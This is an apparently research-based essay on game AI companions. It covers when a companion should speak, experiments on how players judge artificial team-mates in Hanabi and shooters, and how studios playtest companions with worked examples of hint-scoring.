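A cooldown is a minimum time before a character may do something again. It's useful because a remark becomes more annoying each time the player hears it, so one that was worth making in the first hour may not be worth repeating in the second. Suppose a wanted remark gains 4 points, and an unwanted one loses 1 point the first time and 4 points the fifth time. The character should then speak only if the probability that the player wants the remark is above 0.2 the first time and above 0.5 the fifth time.

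Distance can also limit speech. According to Kill Screen, Ellie says certain lines in *The Last of Us* only when Joel is within a metre of her, such as swearing when one of the infected is lurking nearby. The report doesn't explain the choice, but it makes sense for a remark that sounds muttered to the person next to her, since it would sound like an alarm if she shouted it across a room.

In *BioShock Infinite*, Elizabeth looks at objects and talks about them. Wallace reports that the programmers gave her different timers and cooldowns for looking at different things so her interest would seem natural. If she found something while she was off screen, she often sighed or said "hmm" to draw the player over.

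A companion can offer information by sighing, without saying what she has found or telling the player to come. A busy player can ignore the sigh without missing an instruction. If the player turns round, that is some evidence that they have time for whatever she has to show them. This is weaker evidence than a request for a hint, because people also turn round when they're startled.

Ken Levine, who led the game, told TIME that Elizabeth should inform players about their options, as signs had done in the first *BioShock*, without reminding them of the Microsoft Office paperclip. In one scene, she points out two parts of a level that the player could visit. Levine also didn't want her to tell the player to do the right thing, because a character who did that would be "a pill", not a person. Using a character instead of signs adds some risks, because a character can moralise and is harder to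 ignore.

### Helpers that watch the screen

Some newer helpers are separate programs that run alongside a game and interpret the picture on the screen. Huxiu's *AI游戏陪玩，是个伪需求吗？* (*Are AI Gaming Companions a False Need?*, 2026) describes several. Doudou AI and OBeeBee are cartoon characters at the edge of the screen that praise the player, joke and comment without being asked. Hakko AI concentrates on spoken tactical advice for players who are stuck and don't want to stop to look up a guide. Device makers are interested too, and Takahashi's *IrisGo brings in-game AI assistance to Acer's handheld gaming devices* (1 December 2026) reports on one example.

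An outside helper can work with many games without their developers' cooperation. But it has to interpret images, whereas Valve's characters could look up facts. If a lever is behind the player, the helper may not know whether they have pulled it unless it saw them do it and remembers. If it misreads the screen, its comment could be false as well as unwanted.

*CoPlay* (2026) teaches a model when to speak. It introduces a set of game videos with labelled events, including 1,635 for training, and uses the set to train and test a companion called CoPlayer in two modes. In the reactive mode, CoPlayer answers a question using the last minute of video. In the proactive mode, it gets one request at the start and then watches the whole session. At each step it chooses between talking and staying silent, words any remark it makes, and picks out what to keep in memory.

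The proactive mode is much harder to get right because the companion can make a mistake at almost any moment. If it decides every second whether to speak, and wrongly speaks just 1 per cent of the time, it will make about 36 unwanted remarks in a one-hour session. The opening request helps because a player who has asked for warnings about ambushes is more likely to welcome them.

*CoPlay* also criticises typical companions for offering generic comfort after a defeat, such as wishing the player luck in the next game, without advice based on what happened. The researchers found that CoPlayer did better than leading general models on their tests, but they say practical limits still keep it from being a reliable companion.

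*Proact-VL* (2026) presents another model for real-time commentary and guidance. In one example from the action game *Black Myth: Wukong*, the model compares pieces of equipment by weighing a special effect and a 5 per cent chance of a critical hit against their defence values. The researchers praise it for sounding like a human streamer, someone who broadcasts their play to an audience. But streamers may be a poor guide to when a companion should speak. They talk through quiet stretches because viewers tend to leave a silent broadcast, whereas a player working on a puzzle might want some peace.

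There is little evidence so far about whether players like these interruptions. Huxiu says AI gaming companions have gone from novelties to part of ordinary players' lives, but gives no figures for how often people mute the screen-watching kind or switch it off. The article's largest number, more than 40 million, counts AI followers inside a single online game, NetEase's *Nishuihan*. It shows that the feature is widespread there, but not whether players of other games want a companion that comments on their mistakes.

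Chinese law now affects what AI game companions say. According to Huxiu, rules that took effect in July 2026 forbid human-like AI services to flatter users excessively, which could be awkward for a product partly meant to praise the player. The services must also remind anyone who has used them continuously for more than two hours how long they have been on. Similarly, in the 3DS version of Nintendo's *Ocarina of Time*, Navi asks every 60 minutes whether the player would like a break.

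## How good a partner should be, and whom players blame

A player who mutes a talkative companion may dislike its remarks, or may dislike hearing them from a machine. Complaints rarely reveal which, because players normally know that a companion is a program. Researchers can distinguish the two reasons by changing what players believe about a partner while keeping the partner the same.

### The same team-mate under two names

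In *Are artificial team mates scapegoats in computer games* (2011), Tim Merritt, Kevin McGee and colleagues had 16 people play variations of a team game and varied what players believed about their team-mates. Some team-mates were human and some were programs, and players sometimes believed they had the other kind. Players assigned credit and blame differently depending on what they believed, and they misjudged how skilled their team-mates were. Ong's thesis *Closing the Gap* (2014), which McGee supervised, lists this among the findings that people respond more favourably to human team-mates than to artificial ones.

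The next experiment compared what players did with what they said they had done. In *Protecting artificial team mates more seems like less* (2012), 32 people played one session with a program and another with a team-mate they presumed to be human. They could yell at an enemy to draw its fire away from their team-mate. Players overwhelmingly claimed to have done this more often for the presumed human, but the game's logs showed they had done it more often for the program.

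Perhaps players remember taking a bullet for a person better than taking one for a machine. Either way, players can misreport how they treated a companion, even getting the direction of a difference wrong. Their reports of whether they liked the companion are less prone to this problem, since no log could show them to be wrong.

Ong then looked for ways to make players treat the two kinds of team-mate more alike. The "human" in his experiments was always the same program as the AI, but he told players it was a person joining over the network. In his first game, Defend the Pass, the player and a team-mate shoot at 30 monsters trying to escape through a gap. Before each game, the player puts the team-mate either behind a wall or in the gap. A team-mate in the gap always dies, but fewer monsters escape. Ong had 73 students play five games with each team-mate. About half could see the team's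 score.

In the second game, Return the Ball, 61 students chose which of two paddles to control and left the other to their team-mate. Only the front paddle can hit the ball. Ong told half the players that the position of the back paddle affects where the ball falls next, so the player at the back can help. The others didn't know this and had good reason to think the back player was useless.

After playing with both team-mates, players rated how emotionally difficult it had been to choose a position, on a scale up to 10.

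| Version | How often players gave the AI the worse position | How often they gave it to the "human" | Difficulty with the AI | Difficulty with the "human" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defend the Pass, score shown | 71% | 55% | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| Defend the Pass, score hidden | 51% | 44% | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| Return the Ball, back player seems useless | 66% | 55% | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Return the Ball, back player can help | 50% | 47% | 1.8 | 2.2 |

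Hiding the score reduced the gap in Defend the Pass from 16 percentage points to 7. Ong reports that the smaller gap wasn't statistically significant, but its *t* value of 1.87 was close to the required 2.03 or so, so some difference may well have remained. Players also found sacrificing a supposed person about twice as difficult as sacrificing a program, whether or not they could see the score.

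Giving the back player a useful job worked better. Players then treated the two team-mates almost identically, and most of the difference in emotional difficulty disappeared. But Ong both told players that the back paddle mattered and made the program move it helpfully instead of at random, so the result doesn't show which change was responsible.

These players don't seem to have been hostile to machines in general, since hostile players should have kept giving the AI the back paddle after that paddle became useful. Ong's explanation is that players care about a human team-mate's experience of the game and will accept a worse result to protect it. A person stuck with a useless paddle may get bored and a program presumably won't, so it's reasonable to give the program the dull job.

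Ong saw no sign that players doubted the "human" partner was real, but he didn't ask them directly. He relied on earlier studies, in which people who had doubts made them obvious. If some players kept their doubts to themselves, the real effect of believing in a human partner could be larger than the table shows.

Wehbe also used deception in a blind study and found that people care whether their team-mates are human even though they can't always tell. Interviews suggested that players can enjoy a game more if they believe they are playing with people.

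Making a companion seem more human might therefore help, but it could also lead players to blame the companion more. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo found that people blame an AI more for moral wrongdoing when they see it as having a humanlike mind. Losing a gunfight isn't a moral offence, so this finding may not carry over to games. Meier, Wylie and Laham point out in *Who's to Blame?* that earlier research on blame mostly looked at one agent acting alone or at a person supervising a machine. In a game, by contrast, the player and the companion both act independently, and a failure may be partly the fault of each.

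### A better score with a partner people disliked

In the experiments on belief, the program stayed the same and its label changed. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) changed the program instead. Their players knew that both partners were programs, but not which one they were playing with.

Hanabi is a card game in which everybody wins or loses together. The players build five piles, one for each colour, by adding cards in order from 1 to 5. They can see their partner's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or give one of a limited number of hints. A hint identifies all of the partner's cards of one colour or one number. The highest possible score is 25, and the third wrongly played card ends the game.

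Because hints contain so little information, players have to work out why their partner gave them. Suppose your partner points out your only red card, and the next card on the red pile has to be a 2. You can't tell from the hint alone that your card is a 2, but your partner can see the card and probably wants you to play it. This is goal recognition again, except that each player has to infer the other's goals.

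Siu's team had 29 people play three games with each of two programs, in varying order. SmartBot follows human-written rules. Other-Play learned by playing the game, using a training method designed to prepare it for unfamiliar partners. The researchers expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to prefer it.

Scores with SmartBot and Other-Play did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better and considered it the better player. Only mental effort showed no clear difference, and players who found Other-Play less tiring had often become frustrated and given up on cooperating with it.

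With only 29 people, the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the two programs were equally effective. Three players reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, yet all three preferred SmartBot as strongly as the questionnaire allowed. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and only 35 with SmartBot.

People seem to have been bothered that they couldn't make sense of Other-Play's moves or get it to respond to theirs. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." Programs that learn by playing with copies of themselves can develop private codes, and Other-Play's training doesn't always prevent this. Some versions use a hint about colour to tell the partner to discard their fifth card. A person who took the hint at face value might instead play a card of that colour and use up one of the team's allowed mistakes.

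The 19 players who rated their own experience highest gave Other-Play worse ratings than the 10 others did on five questions, including those about teamwork and comfort, but the two groups rated SmartBot about equally. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, and that much of what they know is useless with an unpredictable partner. Game companions could have the same problem, because the players who know a game best may be the first to notice that a companion doesn't play like a person.

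### Newer partners

In a much larger experiment, people did not generally prefer partners with hand-written rules. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, tested eight Hanabi programs with 241 people. This time, people rated SmartBot and Other-Play similarly. The best-rated partners included programs trained with Off-Belief Learning, a method that discourages private codes.

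The score was again a poor predictor of which partners people liked. Players judged partners harshly for visibly irrational moves, such as discarding a card that the partner had good reason to think was playable. How a program acquired its strategy seems to matter less than whether its moves make sense to the human player.

It isn't clear why the preference for SmartBot disappeared. Most players in the first experiment considered themselves experienced, and experienced players were the ones who objected to Other-Play, so a different mix of players could have changed the result. The first finding may also have been partly due to chance, since the sample was small.

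*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) added human partners to the comparison. Ninety-four students each played two games of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based program called Piers and two with a learned program called Rainbow. After each pair of games, the researchers told the students whether their partner had been human, then asked for ratings from 1 to 6.

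| Partner | Cooperativity | Predictability question |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Piers (rule-based) | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Rainbow (learned) | 2.4 | 2.3 |

Piers came close to the human partners overall and matched them on predictability. Its rules came from how people play, which probably helped. Players felt much less like part of a team with Rainbow than with either of the others.

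Players may have given Rainbow low ratings because it was unpredictable, because it played badly or for both reasons. It had learned by playing with Piers, and programs that train with a single partner typically make more mistakes with anyone else. The programs trained with Off-Belief Learning show that a learned partner can do much better, so Rainbow's ratings aren't evidence against learned partners in general.

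Players knew that Piers was a program when they rated it, so prejudice against artificial partners might explain some of the 0.4-point gap between Piers and the human partners. It can't easily explain the 1.3-point gap between Piers and Rainbow, because players knew that both were programs.

### Can a companion be too good?

None of these experiments found that people resented a partner for playing too well. In Attig and colleagues' study, players who rated a partner as more competent also tended to rate it as more cooperative, with correlations from 0.67 to 0.84 (1 is a perfect correlation). Ratings of the partner's warmth correlated less strongly with cooperativeness. This doesn't prove that competence made people like a partner, since someone who enjoyed a game might rate everything highly.

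In July 2026, Seong Jun-sik, who leads AI research for games at Krafton, told journalists about the opposite problem, that players dislike AI bots that are too good. 곽민구 (2026) reports for the Korean news site iNews24 that Krafton was therefore developing PUBG Ally at a range of skill levels, from one that merely fills an empty place to one as good as a human player. Seong said the aim was a humanlike character people would want as a partner, rather than one that beats them by playing too well.

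This is a developer's judgement, not a measurement, but it fits what happened when Naughty Dog gave Ellie a gun and she made the game too easy. It is also compatible with the Hanabi results. Hanabi players take turns and share one score, so a partner's good move improves a player's chance of winning without taking away any of their turns. In a shooter, a companion's kills leave fewer enemies for the player.

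Players are therefore more likely to welcome a companion's skill in jobs that take no targets from them, such as Elizabeth throwing supplies. A companion that does these jobs very well may never seem too good, but one that solves the puzzles would.

Players also value companions for reasons other than skill. *I'm Glad You Are on My Side* (Emmerich, Ring and Masuch, 2018) examined how to design compelling companions. Bouquet and colleagues later built on that research to identify 17 characteristics that matter, including how much the companion affects the story, how useful it is in play, and what it and the player's character owe each other. The player quoted by Guckelsberger and colleagues, who disliked a companion for heading to the exit before helping, was complaining about the last of these. Greater skill would not have fixed the problem unless the companion's priorities also changed.

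### Four explanations

When players dislike an artificial partner, there are at least four possible reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

- **Lost agency.** The partner does what the player wanted to do, or makes the player's own actions pointless. A studio could weaken the companion or let the player decide when it acts.
- **Unpredictability.** The player can't tell what the partner will do next or what its last move meant. The companion needs to behave in ways that people can interpret, even if this makes it slightly less effective.
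- **Unfair credit.** The partner gets the credit for the player's work, or the player suffers for the partner's mistakes. A studio could change how the game assigns points and penalties.
- **Prejudice.** The player judges the same behaviour more harshly because it comes from a machine. Improving the companion's behaviour may not help much.

The experiments differ in which of these they can test.

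| Comparison | Lost agency | Unpredictability | Unfair credit | Prejudice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One program, presented as human or as AI (Ong) | Same for both labels | Same for both labels | Not tested | Tested, but mixed with concern for a person |
| Two unnamed programs (Siu and colleagues, 2021) | May differ | Differs | Not tested | Can't explain the difference |
| A person and two programs, revealed before the ratings (Attig and colleagues) | May differ | Differs | Not tested | Could explain only the gap between the person and the programs |

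Unpredictability has the best support. It fits the comments about Other-Play, the experts' harsher ratings and the success of programs trained to avoid private codes. But in Hanabi, unpredictability is hard to separate from lost agency, because a partner that ignores your hints is unpredictable and also makes your hints worthless. One player could have been complaining about either when they said, after Other-Play had ignored several hints, "At this point, I don't know what the point is."

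Prejudice against machines can't explain why people preferred one program to another. It could also have had little effect on the ratings of CAPIR's dog, since players didn't know whether a person or the program was controlling it. The experiments on belief show that a label can change how people behave, but Ong's results suggest that players may be making an extra effort for a person rather than being unfair to a machine. The changes in blame in the 2011 experiment look more like prejudice, because whether a team-mate can get bored has no bearing on who made a mistake.

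The 2011 experiment shows that beliefs affect whom players credit, but it doesn't show that unfair credit makes them dislike a companion. Researchers could test this by having a companion weaken ten enemies and leave the final shot at each to the player. One version of the game would record the kills as the player's, and another would record them as the companion's. If players liked the companion less in the second version, credit would have to be the reason, because the fighting would be the same.

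A similar experiment could test whether players mind losing agency. The companion would shoot the same five guards in both versions, but in one it would wait for the player to press a button. If people preferred that version, control would matter separately from skill. The button would also make the shots easier to predict, so to test predictability separately, a third version could have the companion announce each shot a second before firing, without waiting for permission. None of the experiments described here made these comparisons, so they can't show whether Krafton's players object to a bot's skill or to having nothing left to do.

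### Short games and long companionship

Most of these studies involved fewer than 100 people, often students, who played for a few hours at most. Someone who travels with Ellie through a whole story, or spends weeks raising a creature in *Black & White*, has a very different relationship with a companion.

The objection is serious for any claim about the size of an effect or which program people like best. SmartBot had a clear lead among 29 players, but it disappeared when Siu's team tested 241. Sixteen players are enough to show that beliefs can affect blame, but far too few to estimate how much.

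A few clear cases are enough to show that people can dislike a partner who helps them win. One player scored twice as many points with Other-Play as with SmartBot and still strongly preferred SmartBot. A studio would be unwise to assume that players will prefer whichever companion helps them score higher.

Time could change players' opinions in either direction. In the 2021 experiment, scores were higher in the last three games than in the first three, so people were still learning when it ended. After fifty games, a player might understand Other-Play's private codes and come to like it. Familiarity can also lower players' opinions, as when players of *Arctic Awakening* stopped laughing about landing on Alfie. Attig and colleagues distinguish cooperation within a single task from a relationship that develops over many, and acknowledge that two games with each partner allow for only a little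 of that development.

A Hanabi partner also lacks much of what makes somebody a companion. It has no body to block a doorway, no voice and no story, and it is the player's equal rather than a helper. The results probably apply better to a partner like Ella in PUBG, whom many people will have played with for only a few short matches, than to Ellie or Atreus. But even Ally remembers requests from one match to the next, so a player's opinion of it after a month may depend on things an afternoon's experiment could not include.

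## How studios test companions with players

A studio usually has a narrower question than the researchers who compared Hanabi partners. It wants to know why one companion annoys people, and it has to find out while it can still change the companion. Studios usually do this with a playtest, in which people outside the development team play an unfinished game while the studio records what they do.

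Researchers have to infer a tester's intent, as the companion does, but they can also ask the tester, watch the moment again and compare the tester's actions with other people's.

### One ignored hint

Suppose a tester has spent two minutes near a locked gate. The companion says a lever might open it, and the tester walks off in the other direction. The tester may not have heard, may not have believed the companion, or may have been looking at carvings and had no interest in the gate. Only in the last case did the companion misread what the tester wanted.

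A silent observer sees the tester walk off and may hear a groan. In slides for a playtesting talk, Ambinder (2009), an experimental psychologist at Valve, writes that nothing beats watching people play. He also warns that behaviour needs interpretation and that one memorable event can bias that interpretation. An observer who already thinks the companion talks too much may take the groan as proof.

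Some studios ask testers to think aloud, describing what they are doing as they play. If this tester mentioned the carvings ten seconds before the hint, the researchers have evidence of intent that the hint can't have influenced. Ambinder considers the method good for "why" questions but distracting and sometimes inaccurate. It also seems awkward for testing a talking companion, because testers may talk over the remark the studio wants to test.

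Testers can instead comment on a video of their session afterwards. As UC Santa Cruz's *Testing Methods* points out, this means they don't have to talk while they play. Gow, Cairns and colleagues (2010) tried it with a game's tutorial level and gave players a list of words to help them describe their experience. Researchers can stop the video just before the hint and ask what the tester was trying to do. By then, though, the tester knows how the puzzle ended and may remember aimless wandering as a plan.

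Interviews have a similar weakness. Ambinder thinks that questions can establish what a player intended, but he notes that "people don't know why they do what they do". Valve has testers fill in a survey, then questions them individually and finally as a group, presumably to keep the most confident tester from influencing what the others remember.

Questionnaires make answers easy to compare but remove detail. Suppose 100 people rate how much a companion talks, from 1 (far too little) to 7 (far too much). If 50 of them answer 2 and the other 50 answer 6, the average is 4, which looks perfect even though half of them think the companion talks too little and half think it talks too much.

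Telemetry, the automatic record of what players do, can cover every player and every minute of play. *Gameplay Metrics in Game User Research* (Drachen, Canossa and Sørensen, 2013) describes how *Tomb Raider: Underworld*, an adventure game with a built-in help system, logged which puzzles players asked for help with and where they stood when they asked. Designers can see from this log where players wanted hints, but not which players were stuck and never asked. If a companion gives a hint without being asked, the log records the hint but not whether the player wanted it.

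Eye tracking could show whether the tester at the gate was looking at the lever or the carvings. Ambinder calls it an effective measure of attention, but expensive, slow to analyse and sometimes intrusive.

Small studios have to choose among these methods. The independent developers interviewed for *Pre-Release Experimentation in Indie Game Development* (2024) all watched outside players, and several added surveys. Open interviews took too much time, and telemetry needed somebody to build the data pipeline and analyse the data. Even so, one developer thought testing with outsiders reduced the risk of problems that are very hard or costly to correct.

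### From a number to a reason

Microsoft's researchers built a system called TRUE (Tracking Real-Time User Experience) because logs record what players did but not why. TRUE links logged events to players' answers to short questions and to video of the session, so researchers can trace a number in the data to the moments of play that produced it.

Here is how that might work for a companion, with invented figures.

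1. The log shows that 12 of 40 testers fell off the same bridge.
2. The researchers check what happened just before each fall. In ten cases, the companion had shouted "Go left!" within the previous five seconds.
3. A short question after each fall asks players what they were trying to do. Most of the ten answer that they were following the companion's advice.
4. The video shows that the companion was facing the player, so players who took her to mean her own left went right.

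Drachen and colleagues call the first two steps a drill-down analysis, in which researchers examine data in increasing detail until they find an answer. The players trusted the companion but misunderstood her. If the team had stopped after those two steps, it might have concluded that players ignore her, a problem that needs a different fix.

Microsoft combined logs and video when it released a public test version of the shooter *Halo 5: Guardians* in late 2014. According to Microsoft's *The high-tech research behind making Halo 5*, players seemed to be winning a supposedly rare medal every few minutes. Gameranx reports that the team watched videos of those players. The medal was meant for catching a gun in mid-air after a grenade explosion, but players were getting it for blowing a gun across the floor, walking over and picking it up.

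A team also has to decide what counts as a good result. Davis, Steury and Pagulayan (2005), in *A survey method for assessing perceptions of a game*, point out that the primary goal of a game is enjoyment, which is rarely the case for office software. Halving the time a task takes might be a success in office software, but if a companion's hints halve the time players spend on a puzzle, the designer should first ask whether players wanted to spend that time.

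### Fixing a fault before the next tester arrives

*Using the RITE method to improve products* (Medlock, Wixon and colleagues, 2002) describes a way to find faults, fix them and check the fixes during the same round of testing. RITE stands for Rapid Iterative Testing and Evaluation. After each participant's session, the researcher and the developers meet and sort the problems they saw into four categories. The companion faults in this table are invented.

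| What the team thinks | What it does | Example with a companion |
|---|---|---|
| The cause and a quick fix are both obvious | Fixes it and tests the fix on the next participant | She recommends a lever the player has already pulled |
| The cause and the fix are obvious, but the fix takes time | Starts work and uses the new version once it's ready | She blocks the only way out of a room |
| The cause isn't obvious | Watches more participants | People ignore one of her hints |
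| Something about the test may be to blame | Watches more participants | A tester keeps waiting for her because the researcher mentioned her |

Medlock's team used the method on the tutorial for *Age of Empires II*, with 16 participants who had never played a strategy game. The first was supposed to gather wood but couldn't see any trees on the screen, and was confused for a long time. The developers then put some trees in view and had the tutorial teach people how to look for more. None of the other 15 participants had the problem.

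Another fault took two attempts to fix. The tutorial told people to "train" swordsmen, and six of the first eight participants failed to produce new units. They thought they had to turn their villagers into soldiers, so they marched them to the barracks. The game used "train" in some places and "create" in others. The team blamed the inconsistency and used "train" everywhere, but the next participant made the same mistake. The team then used "create" everywhere, and the problem didn't recur with the last seven participants.

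The team found 31 problems and fixed 30 of them, changing the tutorial six times. Of the 36 fixes, 6 were second attempts at problems the first fix hadn't solved. The paper gives this as 20 per cent (6 out of 30), but it is 17 per cent of all 36 fixes.

Six more people played after the last change, and none of the fixed problems came back. If a fault would affect 30 per cent of people, the chance that all six would avoid it is 0.7⁶, or about 12 per cent, so six sessions would expose it about 88 per cent of the time. For a fault that would affect 10 per cent of people, the chance of exposing it is only 47 per cent. These figures are the chances of noticing any one fault if it was still there. Medlock and colleagues present them as the likelihood that all the fixes worked, which is too generous.

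Some specialists whom Medlock and colleagues surveyed objected that a problem seen in one person may never occur again. The researchers answer with an example. If a tester can't distinguish a red marker from a green one and turns out to be colour-blind, the testing team doesn't need to see another case. If the markers are black and white and the tester sees normally, one case is puzzling, and the team should wait for more.

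Rapid fixing probably suits a companion's movement better than its remarks. RITE requires the team to agree before testing on which tasks everyone must be able to complete, such as those in a tutorial. Getting through a door is also such a task, but a player who ignores a hint hasn't failed at anything. Most complaints about hints would start in the third category, where the team has to keep watching players.

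### Valve's one- and two-week experiments

Valve used playtests to decide what to build as well as what to repair. Speyrer and Jacobson (2007), in *Valve's Design Process for Creating Half-Life 2*, describe how the team built a rough version of about 15 minutes of the game, tested it and used the results to plan the next week's work. They recommend cycles of one or two weeks, because shorter cycles leave too little time for changes and longer ones waste effort. The team considered a part of the game finished when watching people play it was no longer painful.

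The designers responsible for that part attended the tests but gave no hints and answered no questions, so that testers would play as they would at home. This rule is especially important when testing a companion that gives hints. If a researcher tells a stuck tester about the lever, nobody finds out that the companion should have done so.

Speyrer and Jacobson also advise teams to look for trends and not to overcorrect. Waiting for a trend is much like hysteresis in a companion's movement. If one tester finds Alyx too quiet and the next finds her too chatty, a team that reacts to each will rewrite her lines twice and end up where it started.

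Valve ran 200 two-hour playtest sessions for the first *Half-Life* and spent at least as many hours working out what had happened and what to change, according to San Diego State University's *Playtesting Games 101*. On *Portal*, a later puzzle game, testing began in the first week of production, according to *Valve's Faliszek* (Remo, 2008). In that article, Chet Faliszek, a writer at the studio, argued that developers don't improve a game by deciding that their playtesters are idiots. A companion's programmer may be tempted to blame the tester in this way when the tester misunderstands an instruction that seemed clear to the programmer.

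Valve's designers were wary of relying on questions, and a story from Microsoft supports them. John Hopson, one of two researchers assigned to *Halo 2*, later wrote that he was glad he had failed to kill the game's new online mode in the lab. Polygon's *The time I tried to ruin Halo 2* reports that more than 6.6 million people eventually played the mode. Pixel Poppers' *The time I tried to ruin Halo 2* concludes that people who expect to dislike a design may not dislike it when they play it. Many *Metroid Prime* fans similarly wanted no companion at all, but some seem to have warmed to MacKenzie after playing the full game, which a studio would have missed if it had only asked them beforehand.

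### What testing changed

Alyx is the clearest example of a companion changed by playtesting. In response to what testers did and said, Valve made her follow instead of lead, adjusted her speed over many sessions, and stopped making players wait while she operated power boxes. Observers could see all of these problems without testers explaining them, for example when a player was standing around.

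Medlock and colleagues warn against changing too many things at once, because a team may not be able to tell which change caused a problem. The early Alyx both led players and nagged them. Valve could have separated the effects of leading and nagging by testing one version of Alyx that led silently and another that nagged from behind.

*The Last of Us* also changed after playtests, though the evidence is weaker. According to one second-hand account, Naughty Dog's programmers first wanted Ellie to step aside whenever Joel walked towards her, but this looked unnatural. Playtests reportedly showed that players seldom tried to walk into her when she was standing still, so the team had her stay put until the last second and then tell the player off.

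According to the same account, Naughty Dog scrapped its whole companion system five months before the game shipped and started again. The official summary of Dyckhoff's talk mentions a review of shortcomings and of the reasons for certain decisions, but no restart. Before release, the director spoke of repeated reworking, which makes a late restart believable but doesn't confirm the date. It also isn't clear that playtests prompted it.

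Speyrer and Jacobson consider late playtesting less valuable because it leaves no time for substantial changes. Five months is about 21 weeks, enough for 10 to 21 of Valve's cycles. A team could improve one character a lot in that time, but only if the rest of the game had stopped changing.

### Scoring ten moments

None of these accounts measures how often a companion misreads players. A studio could measure this in four steps for a companion that gives hints.

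1. During play, the game logs every hint, with the time, the state of the puzzle and how much of the solution the hint gave away.
2. It also logs some moments when the companion stayed quiet, including times when the tester had made no progress for two minutes. Otherwise the test couldn't find any missed chances to help.
3. After the session, a researcher plays the video up to a few seconds before each moment, stops it and asks what the tester was trying to do. The researcher then asks whether the tester wanted a hint and, if so, since when.
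4. Only then does the researcher play the rest, and ask whether the companion gave away anything the tester wanted to work out alone.

The order matters because testers who have just seen a good hint may decide they had wanted one. Here are ten invented moments.

| | What the tester was trying to do | Wanted a hint? | Companion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the gate, with no ideas left | Yes | Spoke | Good hint |
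| 2 | Read the carvings | No | Spoke | False alarm |
| 3 | Cross the river, with no ideas left | Yes | Quiet | Miss |
| 4 | Reach a lever, having just worked out what it did | No | Spoke | False alarm, and spoiled the solution |
| 5 | Find a key, after wanting help for three minutes | Yes | Spoke | Wanted, but too late |
| 6 | Explore the cellar | No | Quiet | Rightly quiet |
| 7 | Light the lamps, with no ideas left | Yes | Spoke | Good hint |
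| 8 | Practise a hard jump | No | Quiet | Rightly quiet |
| 9 | Arrange some statues, and wanted only a nudge | Yes | Spoke | Wanted, but spoiled the solution |
| 10 | Answer the telephone | No | Quiet | Rightly quiet |

A false alarm is a hint the player didn't want, and a miss is a silence when the player did want one:

false-alarm rate = unwanted hints ÷ all moments when the player wanted no hint = 2 ÷ 5 = 40 per cent

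miss rate = silences when the player wanted a hint ÷ all moments when the player wanted one = 1 ÷ 5 = 20 per cent

The miss rate makes the companion look better than it was. It spoke at four of the five moments when the tester wanted help, but only two of those hints gave the right help at the right time. Of the other two, one came too late and one gave everything away.

The false-alarm rate depends heavily on which quiet moments the studio includes. If the studio added 45 more moments when the tester was happily exploring and the companion said nothing, the rate would fall to 2 ÷ 50, or 4 per cent, but the companion would be just as annoying. The studio should therefore also report the share of hints that were unwanted, which would stay at 2 out of 6.

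Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Suppose a more cautious version stays quiet at moments 2, 4 and 5. It has no false alarms, but its miss rate doubles to 40 per cent. If a wanted hint gains 4 points and an unwanted one loses 6, as in the earlier example of a spoken hint, the original version scores 4 × 4 − 2 × 6 = 4 points and the cautious one scores 3 × 4 = 12. If an unwanted hint loses only 1 point, the original scores 14 and the cautious version still scores 12. Studios therefore need to decide how bad each error is before they can use the two rates to choose a version.

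Ten moments are also far too few. With one miss out of five, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the miss rate runs from under 1 per cent to about 72 per cent. A hundred moments from a single tester wouldn't be enough either, because the results might reflect only that person's taste in hints.

### Automated players and public betas

In automated playtesting, a program takes the player's place and can play the same room thousands of times overnight. It follows a script or pursues a goal while the game logs faults, such as a companion standing in a doorway for more than three seconds.

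Automated matches are most useful for finding rare faults. Suppose a companion gets stuck in one match out of 1,000. If 16 people play one match each, the chance that any of them will see the fault is 1.6 per cent. Over 3,000 automated matches, the chance that it appears at least once is 95 per cent. Repeated testing is especially important for companions that use a language model, because they can respond differently to the same order each time.

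Automated players also make goal recognition easier to test. The programmer gives the simulated player its goal, so testers know the right answer without interviewing anybody. Macindoe tested his sidekick this way. But if a studio's simulated player always takes the shortest route, the companion may not learn to recognise the goals of people who stop along the way to look at carvings.

A program can identify a remark as irritating only if someone has specified what irritates people. Krafton learned how hard this is to specify when its formula for scoring PUBG Ally ranked the development versions quite differently than its human testers did.

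In a public beta, people play with a companion at home for as long as they like. The studio can't stop the video to ask them a question, and it hears mainly from people who chose to take part. Krafton's public test of Ella in June and July 2026 reached only players who had a suitable graphics card and were willing to try an AI partner. The people who would have most disliked the idea probably stayed in the ordinary mode.

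### What a test session can miss

Ambinder warns that the presence of observers can bias results. A tester who knows the developers are watching may follow a companion's advice out of politeness, or keep working on a puzzle they would have abandoned at home. *Using physiological measures in conjunction with other UX approaches* (2011) argues more broadly that traditional methods can interfere with play and make the experience artificial. Testers' beliefs about whether a partner is human can also distort their answers, so a studio comparing two versions should describe both the same way.

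Short test sessions hide how often a companion repeats itself. Juul (2007) cites Valve's figures for *Half-Life 2: Episode Two*, in which Alyx accompanies the player. Players averaged 27 minutes per session and 4 hours and 41 minutes in total. If a companion repeats a joke every 20 minutes, a tester who plays for 27 minutes hears it once, while the average player hears it 14 times.

The makers of *God of War Ragnarök* got no complaints in playtests about characters who talked too much, but players complained soon after release. Repetition may be one reason for the difference. Another may be that testers struggling with an unfinished game were glad of the hints. A studio could test the effect of repetition by inviting some testers back for several sessions and asking the same questions each time.

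Players can also become more satisfied with a companion while becoming less able to manage without it. A studio can detect this only by taking the companion away. Suppose one group of testers gets hints after 30 seconds and another gets them after three minutes, and both then face a similar puzzle without hints. The first group rates its companion 6 out of 7 and takes nine minutes to solve the last puzzle, while the second rates its companion 5 and takes six minutes. Designers who looked only at the ratings would choose the early hints. With both results, they would have to decide whether they wanted players to feel helped or to get better at puzzles.

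## Which lessons hold for general assistants

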